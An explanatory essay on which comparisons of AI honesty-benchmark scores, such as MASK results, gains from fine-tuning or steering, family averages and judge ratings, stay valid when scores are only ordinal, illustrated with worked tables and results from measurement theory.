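We can choose an f that multiplies all distances in the first of these stretches by K and leaves all other distances unchanged. Gain 1 then grows without limit as K grows, while gain 2 stays the same, so gain 1 is larger when K is large enough. Doing the same to the other stretch makes gain 2 larger. The ranking therefore doesn't determine which gain is larger.

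A gain from 40 to 70 is 30 points, and a gain from 60 to 80 is 20 points. If every point above 70 counts three times, the second gain becomes 10 + 30 = 40 points, while the first stays at 30.

Psychologists encountered this problem in research on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better in one condition at both times, and it also drops by less. Whether people forget more slowly in that condition depends on how the probability of a correct answer rises with the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could describe this relationship. On two of them, people lose less information in the condition with better recall. On another, they lose the same amount in both conditions, and on the last, they lose more in the condition with better recall.

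Loftus argued that if we know only that the curve increases, we can interpret a difference between two changes only when the lines on a graph cross or touch. If two models both improve and we draw a line for each from its score before training to its score after, the lines cross or touch exactly when one gain is nested inside the other or the two are identical. Loftus also considered the graph with the two factors swapped, which here has the models along the bottom, one line for "before" and another for "after". Those lines cross when one model improved and the other got worse.

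Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call a difference between two changes removable if some monotone transformation eliminates it. In an example they borrow from Loftus, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h on a 100 km trip saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Equal increases in speed therefore save different amounts of time. They also examined textbooks, journal articles and citations, questioned psychologists, and concluded that the field was still generally unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's article.

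### Two fine-tunes of the same model

When two fine-tunes start from the same model, the smaller gain always lies within the larger one, because both begin at the same score. The claim "This fine-tune improved honesty more than that one" therefore stays true under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. It means that one fine-tuned model scores higher than the other, which we can read from the ranking.

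The claim that one fine-tune improved honesty "twice as much" as another still isn't meaningful. Suppose a model scores 50, fine-tune X raises its score to 60, and fine-tune Y raises it to 55. The table shows these scores and two sets of new numbers that keep the same order.

| | Start | After Y | After X | Gain from Y | Gain from X | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 50 | 55 | 60 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
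| First rescaling | 50 | 51 | 60 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second rescaling | 50 | 60 | 61 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

The ratio of the gains is

1 + [f(60) − f(55)] / [f(55) − f(50)].

The fraction can be any positive number, so the ratio can be any number above 1. Only an interval scale would fix it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three honesty methods, abbreviated StTP, SwFC and StMP, that change a model's internal activations as it writes. Llama 3.3 70B starts at 53.6% on MASK, and the methods raise its score to 81.2%, 77.1% and 75.5%, respectively. Because all three start from the same score, StTP has the largest gain and StMP the smallest on any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. StTP's gain is 1.26 times StMP's in percentage points, but that ratio can change when the scores are rescaled.

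The order of SwFC and StMP may also be due to chance. They are 1.6 points apart, and with 1,000 separately drawn examples for each method, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points.

The same paper reports larger gains on some kinds of scenario, such as those about known facts, than on others, such as those about statistics. This claim is weaker because each kind of scenario has its own prompts, so each score would need its own f, and even nested gains could then change order. The claim holds for percentage points, but it doesn't show that steering increased the model's disposition to be honest more in one kind of situation than in another.

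### Fine-tunes of different models

Fine-tune A raises one model's honesty score from 50% to 60%, and fine-tune B raises another's from 85% to 90%. These ranges don't overlap, so the order of the scores doesn't determine which gain is larger. Switching between standard ways of expressing a percentage is enough to reverse the comparison.

| How the score x is expressed | Gain from A | Gain from B | Larger gain |
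|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 | A, 2.0 times |
| Probit | 0.253 | 0.245 | A, 1.03 times |
| Log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)) | 0.41 | 0.46 | B, 1.14 times |
| Log of the lie rate with its sign reversed, −ln(1 − x) | 0.22 | 0.41 | B, 1.8 times |

The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard normal curve with that percentage of the area to its left. Statisticians use probit and log-odds for much the same purposes, but here they give different answers about which fine-tune did more. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper that compares both scales with raw probabilities, warns that two factors can have additive effects on one scale and interact on another. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales among the situations where this happens. A lie rate fits both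 descriptions, because it is a share of yes-or-no outcomes and can't go below 0% or above 100%.

Three of the rows can also be described in terms of lies. A prevented 10 lies per 100 prompts, and B prevented 5. A multiplied its model's odds of not lying by 1.5, and B by 1.59. A eliminated a fifth of its model's lies, and B a third.

All of these statements about frequency are true. If a company ran both models on equal numbers of such prompts and wanted to know which fine-tune had prevented more lies to its users, it should use the first. The answer would be A, but that doesn't show that A changed the trait more.

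The ranking does support the claims that both models improved and that the second is still more honest than the first. The second was already more honest before its fine-tune than the first was afterwards, since 85 is above 60.

One common precaution is to repeat the comparison on another scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for measurements between 0 and 1, and advises reporting results under at least two transformations when the right scale is uncertain. This would reveal that the scales disagree about A and B. But agreement between two scales is weak evidence, because a third may disagree. Suppose B had gone from 80% to 85% instead. A's gain would be larger in points (10 against 5) and in log-odds (0.41 against 0.35), but the logarithm of the lie rate would fall more for B (0.29 against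 0.22).

Checking whether one gain is nested inside another takes less work than trying transformations, and it gives a definite answer. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports raising a misaligned model from 46.2% to 79.4% on MASK. SwFC's gain, from 53.6% to 77.1%, falls inside that range. If the post's scores were calculated the same way as those in the steering comparison above, its gain is therefore larger than SwFC's on every order-preserving rescaling.

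The comparison with StTP, which went from 53.6% to 81.2%, comes out differently. The misaligned model gained more points, 33.2 against 27.6, but only StTP's gain includes the stretch from 79.4 to 81.2. If each point in that stretch counts as five, StTP's gain becomes 34.8 and is the larger one. The misaligned model's gain is still larger when measured in log-odds or the logarithm of the lie rate. The ranking alone can't rule out such a sharp bend in the scale, but anyone who could rule it out could keep the claim that the misaligned model gained more.

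### An honesty prompt and representation training

The paper that introduced MASK contains a small experiment with both kinds of comparison. Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama-2-7B and the larger Llama-2-13B more honest. One was a developer system prompt, which comes before all other text and asks the model to be honest and truthful. The other was Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which trains the model to change its internal activations.

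LoRRA runs each training input through the model with two templates, one that calls for honesty and one that calls for dishonesty. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a direction towards honesty. LoRRA then adds a multiple of this direction to the activations for the original input to get a target. Training adjusts small add-on weights in the earlier layers until the activations in later layers come close to the target.

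Ren and colleagues report the gains as +12.2% and +8.8% for the prompt and +6.6% and +13.1% for LoRRA. In their full results, the unmodified chat models lie on 21.5% and 24.7% of examples, so the starting honesty scores were probably 78.5 and 75.3. The percent signs on the gains could mean percentage points or percentages of the starting score. The table uses percentage points.

| | Probable start | With the honesty prompt | With LoRRA |
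|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5 | 90.7 (+12.2) | 85.1 (+6.6) |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.3 | 84.1 (+8.8) | 88.4 (+13.1) |

If the gains are percentages of the starting score, the models scored 88.1 and 81.9 with the prompt, and 83.7 and 85.2 with LoRRA. The verdicts below are the same on either reading.

The prompt did better than LoRRA on the 7B model and worse on the 13B model. Both claims hold under every rescaling, because each compares two interventions on one model, which doesn't require knowing the starting score. The reversal between the models also holds, since it is just the two claims together. It is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples. The methods are 5.6 points apart on one model and 4.3 on the other, and with 1,500 examples the standard errors are about 1.2 and 1.3 points. These standard errors don't include variation from repeating the LoRRA training.

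Ren and colleagues wrote in their Alignment Forum summary that the prompt improved honesty by about 12% and that LoRRA "improved results further", by about 14% in some cases. A reader would conclude that LoRRA is the better method. But on the smaller model, LoRRA raised the score by only about half as many points as the prompt did, so the summary leaves out the only finding about the two methods that holds on every scale.

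Scores that only give an order don't support the claim that LoRRA worked twice as well on the 13B model as on the 7B model, even though the gains were 13.1 and 6.6 points. If each point between 78.5 and 85.1 stands for ten times as much honesty as a point elsewhere, the gain on the 7B model becomes 66 and the gain on the 13B model becomes 66 + 6.5 = 72.5. The ratio then falls from 2.0 to 1.1. Familiar transformations would not have revealed this problem, because the ratio is about 2.0 in log-odds and 2.1 in the logarithm of the lie rate.

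The weaker claim that LoRRA worked better on the larger model still holds if the starting scores are right, because the smaller model's gain, from 78.5 to 85.1, lies within the larger model's, from 75.3 to 88.4. This depends on the order of the two starting scores and the order of the two final scores. Both pairs are a little over 3 points apart, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.2 points if we treat the examples as independent draws, so the evidence for this ordering is reasonable but not overwhelming.

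The matching claim about the prompt, that it helped the smaller model more, fails. The prompt raised the 7B model's score from 78.5 to 90.7 and the 13B model's from 75.3 to 84.1, so each gain covers part of the scale that the other does not. If points below 78.5 count three times as much, the 13B model's gain rises from 8.8 to 15.2, which is more than the 7B model's 12.2.

### The shape of a training curve

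Developers often test a model at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during a training run, and plot the scores as a curve. The checkpoints are all versions of one model scored on the same test, so a single f applies to the whole curve. The table shows scores from an invented run and two rescalings of them.

| Thousands of training steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
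| Original scores | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 72 |
| Squared, divided by 100 | 16 | 36 | 49 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 51.8 |
| New numbers, same order | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

In every row, the honesty score rises for the first 3,000 steps, stays level until step 4,000 and then falls. The peak is at the same checkpoints in each row, and the last checkpoint scores higher than the one at 2,000 steps but lower than the peak. These claims compare one score with another, so they stay true under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

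Claims about the speed of progress can change when the scores are rescaled, even if their order stays the same. Progress slows down in the original scores, with gains of 20, 10 and 5 points in the first three intervals, but speeds up in the last row, with gains of 10, 20 and 40. The claim that most of the gain came early also fails, because the first 1,000 steps account for 57% of the total rise in the original scores, just under 50% after squaring, and 14% in the last row. *Discourse on measurement* reaches the same conclusion about memory research. If recall rates give only the order of memory strengths, it is not meaningful to claim that memory strength "decreased faster" in one condition.

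Some comparisons of speed between two runs need only an order. If both runs start from the same model and one scores higher after 1,000 steps, that run has gained more, and so improved faster, over those steps under every rescaling that preserves the order. The order alone can't show that it improved twice as fast. If each curve is an average over several random seeds, the comparison may not hold, because rescaling the individual scores can change which average is higher.

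If the scores on a plateau are exactly equal, they stay equal under any rescaling that preserves order. But real scores are seldom exactly equal, and people usually call a curve flat when it moves by less than a point or two, which a rescaling can stretch into a large rise. A developer can instead say that the test did not establish which checkpoint was more honest, which is a claim about the evidence for an order.

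Researchers have had a similar argument about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Honesty tests can produce the same effect. Suppose a model's chance of lying on each attempt falls steadily from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a tester counts an example as honest only if the model avoids lying in ten independent attempts. The score then goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. The steady improvement now looks like a late jump, even though the two curves are monotone rescalings of each other.

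*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later showed that the choice of metric doesn't explain every curve that stays level and then rises. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold, even when smooth metrics were used. Whether a curve is level before it rises depends only on the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing function can turn a steady rise into a level stretch. A small test can still make a steady rise look level, because scores of 0.1% and 0.6% are hard to tell apart with a few hundred examples.

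One way to compare how quickly two runs improve is to count training steps instead of points. Suppose one run first scores above a reference model after 2,000 steps and another does so after 4,000. Rescaling the honesty scores doesn't change when either run passes the reference model, and step counts have a true zero. "The first run needed half as many steps as the second to become more honest than the reference model" is therefore meaningful, even though it contains a ratio. The ratio applies only to that reference model, and the second run might be the first to pass a more honest one.

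## Checking averages over ratings, model families and repeated runs

Developers often average honesty scores across the models in a family, repeated runs of one training procedure, or transcripts that a judge has rated. A claim such as "family X is more honest on average than family Y" depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and a monotone rescaling can change those gaps.

Suppose family X has two models, which score 50 and 96, and family Y has two that score 70 and 72.

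| | Family X | Family Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50, 96 | 70, 72 | |
| Mean score | 73 | 71 | X |
| Mean of the natural logarithms | 4.238 | 4.263 | Y |
| The same, converted back (geometric mean) | 69.3 | 71.0 | Y |

Taking logarithms of the scores keeps all four models in the same order but reverses the order of the two averages. X has the higher plain mean because its better model scores 24 points above Y's better one, while its worse model scores 20 points below Y's worse one. Logarithms shrink gaps between high scores more than gaps between low ones, so the 20-point gap becomes the larger of the two.

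If the scores are one minus the lie rate on the same prompts, the plain mean is still useful for predicting how often a family's models would lie. A company that splits such prompts evenly between a family's two models would get lies on 27% of them from X and 29% from Y. But this difference doesn't show that X's models have more of the trait on average.

### When the order of two means is safe

Some comparisons of means do survive every monotone rescaling. Take two groups of n scores and sort each from lowest to highest, as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. Then group X's mean is at least as high as group Y's under every strictly increasing f if and only if

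xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

For one direction of the proof, if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, then f(xᵢ) ≥ f(yᵢ) for every i. Averaging these n inequalities gives X a mean at least as high as Y's after applying f. If at least one pair is unequal, X's mean is strictly higher.

For the other direction, suppose that xₖ < yₖ for some k. At most n − k of X's scores lie above xₖ. At least n − k + 1 of Y's scores do, since yₖ and every score after it are above xₖ. Let f leave every score up to xₖ unchanged and add a positive constant K to every score above it. This f is strictly increasing, and it adds K to at least one more score in Y than in X. If K is large enough, Y has the higher mean.

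The condition on the sorted lists is the same as stochastic dominance, which requires the share of scores above every threshold to be at least as large in X as in Y. If xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, then whenever a score in Y is above a threshold, so is its partner in X. If some xₖ is below yₖ, then a larger share of Y than of X is above the threshold xₖ, as the proof showed. When neither group dominates, one rescaling gives X the higher mean and another gives Y the higher mean, so the order of the scores doesn't determine which mean is higher.

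To check a claim about means, we therefore sort both lists and compare them entry by entry. For the two families, X's 50 is below 70 but its 96 is above 72, so the claim fails the check. If X's weaker model had scored 71, X would be ahead in both comparisons, and its mean would stay higher under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. When the groups differ in size, we can repeat entries until the lists have the same length. With two models in one family and three in the other, we repeat each score in the first list three times and each score in the second list twice, which leaves both means unchanged.

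The earlier rule for nested gains is a special case, because a gain from a to b is larger than a gain from c to d exactly when the mean of b and c is higher than the mean of a and d. For the gains from 40 to 80 and from 50 to 70, this means comparing the sorted pair 50, 80 with the pair 40, 70. The first pair dominates the second because 50 is higher than 40 and 80 is higher than 70.

In the 2025 MASK results, the two Claude models that Ren and colleagues tested scored 66.6 and 73.4, and the three models with GPT in their names scored 54.7, 55.5 and 56.5. Every Claude model scored above every GPT model, so the Claude models have the higher mean on any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The comparison between GPT and DeepSeek is less clear. The three DeepSeek models scored 46.5, 54.4 and 57.1, so GPT has the higher plain mean, 55.6 to 52.7. GPT's lowest and middle scores are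 also higher than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's best model is 0.6 points ahead of GPT's best. DeepSeek would have the higher mean only if each point between 56.5 and 57.1 counted about 16 times as much as a point elsewhere. The 0.6-point lead may also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.8 points if we treat the examples as independent draws. The order of the scores therefore doesn't establish that GPT's mean is higher, although only an unusual scale would put DeepSeek ahead.

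A family's average depends on which of its models someone chose to test. If we leave out DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's mean rises to 55.8 and passes GPT's. The dominance check can't correct for that choice.

### Medians and other order statistics

An order statistic is the score at a fixed place in the sorted list, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest. With an odd number of scores, the median is the one in the middle. Because an order statistic is always one of the scores, applying an order-preserving rescaling f to every score also applies f to the order statistic. Comparing the medians of two groups with odd numbers of scores therefore means comparing two models' scores, and the rescaling doesn't change the result.

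When the number of scores is even, most software reports the median as the midpoint between the two middle scores, which is itself a mean. In a family of two models, this "median" is the family's mean, so X would again lead by 73 to 71 and fall behind once we took logarithms. A researcher can instead use the lower or the upper of the two middle scores. The lower scores are 50 for X and 70 for Y, and the upper scores are 96 for X and 72 for Y. Y's weaker model is therefore more honest than X's, while X's stronger model is more honest than Y's. Both claims are meaningful, and someone worried about the worst model that users might encounter would care about the first.

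There is almost nothing else to choose from. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, set out the conditions. Let F be a rule that turns any n scores on one ordinal scale into a single number, and suppose it has these four properties:

- It is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which model has which score.
- It is continuous, so the result doesn't jump when the scores change slightly.
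- It is idempotent, so n equal scores of s give the result s.
- It is comparison meaningful. If we apply the same rescaling to all the scores, the order of the results for any two groups of n scores stays the same, and ties stay ties.

The rules with all four properties are exactly the order statistics. The rescalings in the theorem are the increasing functions that map the range of the scale onto itself. Marichal and Mesiar credit Orlov with the first proof, which was of a slightly stronger version, and Ovchinnikov with extending the result to more general ordered sets.

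The family example shows why the mean fails. A group with scores of 50 and 96 averages 73, so it ties with a group of two models that both score 73. An order-preserving rescaling can leave 50 and 96 unchanged but move 73 to 80. The first group then still averages 73, but the second averages 80, so they no longer tie. An average can avoid this only if it is always one of the group's own scores. Invariance and symmetry then fix its place in the sorted list when the scores all differ, and continuity extends this to lists with ties.

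Relaxing the conditions adds few options for F. Without idempotency, F can also be a constant or a recoded order statistic, such as the square of the median. Without continuity, F can also be the mode (the most common score), which can describe ratings on a short scale but is of little use for lie rates, because they seldom repeat exactly.

### Comparing repeated training runs

Two runs of the same training procedure can produce models with different honesty scores because each run uses a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Suppose a developer runs procedures A and B three times each.

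| | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 62, 70, 71 | 60, 61, 80 | |
| Mean | 67.7 | 67.0 | A |
| Mean after squaring and dividing by 100 | 45.9 | 45.7 | A |
| Mean after cubing and dividing by 10,000 | 31.3 | 31.8 | B |
| Median | 70 | 61 | A |
| Pairings won | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | A |

A still has the higher mean after squaring the scores, but B has the higher mean after cubing them, so a developer who tried only squaring might think the claim was safe. Comparing the sorted lists would have exposed the problem, because A leads in the first two places and B in the third. A's median is higher on every scale.

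The last row of the table pairs every run of A with every run of B and counts who scores higher. Each of A's runs beats 60 and 61 but loses to 80, so A wins six of the nine pairings. The share of pairings that A wins, counting a tie as half, is called the probability of superiority:

P(A > B) + ½ · P(A = B).

Here A wins 6 of the 9 pairings, a share of 0.67. The Mann–Whitney test uses the number of pairings won, and Cliff's delta is the share A wins minus the share it loses, which is 1/3. All three measures depend only on which run scored higher in each pairing, so an order-preserving rescaling leaves them unchanged. A developer who plans to train one more model with each procedure can also use them to estimate which is more likely to score higher.

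Winning six of nine pairings is very weak evidence that the procedures differ. If they were the same, all 20 ways of dividing six different scores into two groups of three would be equally likely, and A would win at least six pairings in 7 of them, or 35% of the time. One procedure or the other would win all nine pairings in 10% of cases, so with three runs each, no result can reach the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. With four runs each, winning all 16 pairings would reach it, since that would happen by chance in only 2 of 70 cases.

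A developer can also report the share of runs above a stated level. For a claim about the trait, the level should again be a reference model's score. Two of A's runs and one of B's beat a reference model that scores 65, and the ratio of two to one is meaningful because it counts runs. But none of A's runs and one of B's beat a reference model that scores 75. Unless one group dominates the other, someone can choose the level that gives the answer they want, so it is best to fix the level before seeing the scores.

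The probability of superiority has a drawback when there are more than two groups. Suppose that procedures P, Q and R give these scores:

| | Scores | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62, 64, 69 | 64 | Beats Q in 5 of 9 pairings |
| Q | 61, 66, 68 | 66 | Beats R in 5 of 9 pairings |
| R | 63, 65, 67 | 65 | Beats P in 5 of 9 pairings |

The comparisons form a circle, even though the nine individual runs can be put in order. Medians can't form a circle because each procedure gets a single number, but they may rank two procedures differently than the pairings do. For example, Q has a higher median than P but scores lower than P in most pairings.

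Ranking all nine runs together and averaging the ranks avoids the circle and gives each procedure an average rank of 5. However, the comparison of P with Q then depends on R, because P moves ahead of Q if the developer drops R and ranks the remaining six runs. Someone comparing three procedures should probably report all three pairwise results, or decide in advance to compare the procedures by their middle or worst run.

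### Judge ratings averaged over transcripts

If a judge rates 100 transcripts from each of two models, the same theorem applies to the two lists of ratings. The sorted lists contain many ties, so it is easier to compare the share of each model's transcripts that score above each rating.

*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) invents answers to the question "How often do you feel sad?" for 100 first-year Marines and 100 first-year college students. A judge who rated how often a model deceived its user could produce the same numbers.

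| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always | Mean, with answers numbered 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2.75 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 | 3.62 |

The students have the higher mean, and a larger share of them answered above "never", "rarely" and "sometimes". But 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students are always sad, so neither group dominates. If we change only the number for "always", from 5 to 14, the Marines have the higher mean, by 5.45 to 5.42. In a second invented data set, the Marines' answers from "never" to "always" are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and the students' are 20% in each category. The students then have the larger share above each category except "always", so no renumbering that keeps the order can give the Marines the higher mean.

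Schnuerch and colleagues are stricter than the theorem requires. They consider a comparison of any summary, including the median, meaningful only when it reflects an ordering of the whole distributions. By Suppes and Zinnes's definition, a comparison of medians is meaningful even when the distributions cross. The stricter view has some merit, though, because a reader who hears only that the typical Marine is less often sad won't learn about the 30% who always are. If a model is honest in most transcripts and flagrantly deceptive in the rest, the deception may matter more than the honesty.

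The observed ratings are also only a sample, so two lists may cross, or fail to cross, by chance. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore compare four statistical descriptions of the data. The first gives both groups the same distribution, the second separates them by a single shift, the third requires only dominance, and the fourth allows any pattern. They then calculate Bayes factors, which measure how much better one description predicts the ratings than another.

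Psychologists usually average ratings without any such check. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", the name for scales running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analyzed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) treated the ratings as evenly spaced numbers.

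Liddell and Kruschke showed that this practice can produce false alarms (finding a difference where there is none), misses (failing to find a real one) and reversals. They assume that each item has an unobserved position on a continuous scale, and that its rating depends on which thresholds that position exceeds. The main graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) shows how the average rating changes with the mean and spread of these positions.

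In this invented example, a judge rates each model's transcripts from 1 to 5, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on the unobserved scale. Each model's transcripts are normally distributed on that scale.

| Model | Mean position | Standard deviation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| E | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| F | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.85 |
| G | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.02 |

Comparing D with E gives a false alarm, because their mean positions are equal but their average ratings differ by a third of a point. F's mean position is higher than D's but its average rating is lower, which is a reversal. G's mean position is well above D's but their average ratings hardly differ, which is a miss. These errors occur because the scale stops at 5. Many transcripts from the three erratic models lie far above 4.5, but the judge can't rate them higher than 5, while the models' worst transcripts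 still pull the average down.

More transcripts would only make these misleading averages more precise. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal ratings of the same thing doesn't reduce the problem, so asking the judge more questions wouldn't help. They found the same errors in interactions, which are differences between differences, such as one model gaining more than another. Any check that treats the ratings as evenly spaced can miss these errors.

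They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the thresholds and the distribution of positions from the ratings. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting these models in R. The models describe ratings better than a plain mean does, but a comparison can still depend on the choice of scale. F's mean position is higher than D's on the scale that makes the positions normal, but stretching the low end of that scale far enough would put D ahead. This is possible because two normal distributions with different spreads always cross, so neither dominates. Economists have long argued about this problem in happiness surveys. If the spreads are equal, the distribution with the higher mean dominates, and it stays ahead under any rescaling.

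### Gaps and trends in school testing

Researchers who study school tests face the same difficulty when they measure gaps between groups of pupils. *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories* warns that gaps based on averages vary under plausible transformations of the scores. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, recommend measures that stay the same under any increasing transformation of the test scale. They used these measures to compare the gap between Hispanic and white pupils in California across four testing programs over seven years, and to compare trends on state reading tests with trends on a national test.

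*A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests* (Ho, 2009) connects the approach to the probability of superiority and to the probability–probability plot. To draw this plot for two groups of models, we plot, for each possible score, the share of the first group at or below it against the share of the second group at or below it. Rescaling changes the scores but not these shares, so the curve stays the same. If one group dominates the other, the curve never crosses the diagonal. The area on one side of the curve is the probability of superiority.

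Since each gap is now a probability, we can compare two gaps, which we can't generally do with differences between means. Suppose three closed models score 60, 70 and 80 on an honesty test and three open models score 50, 65 and 75. The closed models win six of the nine pairings. A year later, new closed models score 40, 55 and 58 on a harder version of the test and new open models score 45, 50 and 57, so the closed models win five of nine. The drop from six wins to five remains even if we rescale each version's scores differently, because each pairing compares two models that took the same version. But it can show a change in the honesty gap only if both versions rank models by the same trait.

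This measure captures how much the groups overlap, so it can't detect changes that leave them completely separate. The closed models, at 60, 70 and 80, would win all nine pairings against open models at 10, 20 and 30. If the open models improved to 40, 50 and 55, the closed models would still win all nine, and the measure would stay at 1.

Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, distinguishes two other common measures. One is the difference between the shares of two groups above a cut-off, and the other is the difference between their scores at a given percentile. A difference between percentiles is in points, so rescaling can stretch it. A difference between shares doesn't change if the cut-off moves with the scores, but it depends on where the tester sets the cut-off. Suppose one family scores 45, 55, 65 and 75 and another scores 40, 50, 60 and 70. At a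 cut-off of 57, half of each family passes, so there is no gap. At 62, half of the first family and a quarter of the second pass. No cut-off can put the second family ahead, because the first dominates.

### Correlations, spreads and effect sizes

A Spearman rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. Monotone rescaling doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't change the correlation. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line. Suppose four models used 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of training compute and have honesty scores of 80, 70, 60 and 50. The rank correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is −0.82 with compute in units and −1 with its logarithm, and nonlinear rescaling of the honesty scores can change it too.

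Comparisons of standard deviations aren't meaningful either, because rescaling the scores can reverse the result even when it preserves their order. If two runs of one procedure score 50 and 62 and two runs of another score 80 and 90, the first procedure looks less consistent because its gap is 12 points and the other's is 10. Squaring each score and dividing by 100 keeps the order but changes the gaps to 13.4 and 17, so the second procedure looks less consistent.

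A standardized effect size, such as Cohen's d, divides the difference between two means by a typical standard deviation. On an interval scale, the result doesn't depend on the choice of unit or zero point. But a monotone rescaling, which preserves only the order of the scores, can change even its sign. For procedures A and B, d is 0.08 in A's favor on the original scores and 0.04 in B's favor after cubing them.

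Ren and colleagues used a rank correlation to test whether larger models are more honest. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, the Spearman correlation between training compute and honesty score was −59.9%, so models trained with more compute tended to score lower. Converting the scores to log-odds or taking the logarithm of compute would not change this figure, because neither changes the ranks. A correlation this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 27 independent models, but models in the same family share data and training methods, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests.

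Unlike rescaling a metric, changing it can put the models in a different order. When Ren and colleagues counted a model as lying on an example if it lied in any of ten runs, the correlation between honesty and compute was still negative but weaker. It also weakened when they dropped the examples on which a model had no consistent belief, which are more common for small models. When they made both changes at once, they found no correlation. Their results are therefore better evidence that honesty didn't rise with compute among these models than that it fell.

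## Combining scores from different honesty tests and judges

When all the scores in a comparison come from one test, the same rescaling applies to all of them. Scores from different tests, judges or versions of a test don't share a scale. If each scale gives only an order, we can rescale test 1 with one strictly increasing function f and test 2 with another, g. A claim is then meaningful only if its truth value stays the same for every choice of f and g. Fewer claims meet this condition than when the same function rescales every score.

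Suppose model A scores 80 on test 1 and 50 on test 2. We can't conclude that A is more honest on test 1 than on test 2, because adding 40 to every test 2 score would keep the models in the same order but raise A's score there to 90. The claim that A beats model B on both tests is still meaningful, because it only compares the two models within each test. A developer can also report that A came second of ten models on test 1 and seventh on test 2. These ranks don't change when the scores are rescaled, but they do depend on which models are included.

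### A composite of two tests

A composite turns a model's scores on several tests into one number, usually by averaging them.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean | Test 2, rescaled | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 58 | 64 | 58 | 64 |

If model A scores 80 on test 1 and 50 on test 2, and model B scores 70 and 58, A has the higher mean, 65 to 64. Rescaling test 2 so that 50 becomes 40 and 58 stays the same puts B ahead, 64 to 60, although neither test's ranking has changed. Comparing the means would still be unreliable if each test were an interval scale, because each would have its own unit. For example, doubling every score on test 2 puts B ahead, 93 to 90.

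When each test has its own scale, the order of two models' mean scores is safe only if one model scores at least as high as the other on every test. If model A scores below model B on even one test, stretching the gap on that test far enough puts B ahead. For example, if A scores 80 and 60 on two tests and B scores 50 and 70, we can lower A's 60 to 20 without changing the order on the second test, and the means become 50 for A and 60 for B. If the tests shared a scale, A would safely beat B, because we could sort each model's scores before comparing them, and A's 80 and 60 are higher than B's 70 and 50.

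If both scores are one minus a lie rate, their mean still gives a correct frequency. On an equal mix of the two sets of prompts, A would lie on 35% and B on 36%.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much a leaderboard can change when each test's scores are rescaled separately. They calculated the effect of replacing part of each test's answer key with random labels, which pulls all the scores on that test toward chance by the same proportion. This shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order on the test. They then searched for the amounts of noise that changed the overall ranking most, while leaving at least 10% of each test's labels intact. Across seven widely used benchmarks that rank models by mean score, the model that moved furthest moved by 18% to 71% of the ranking's length.

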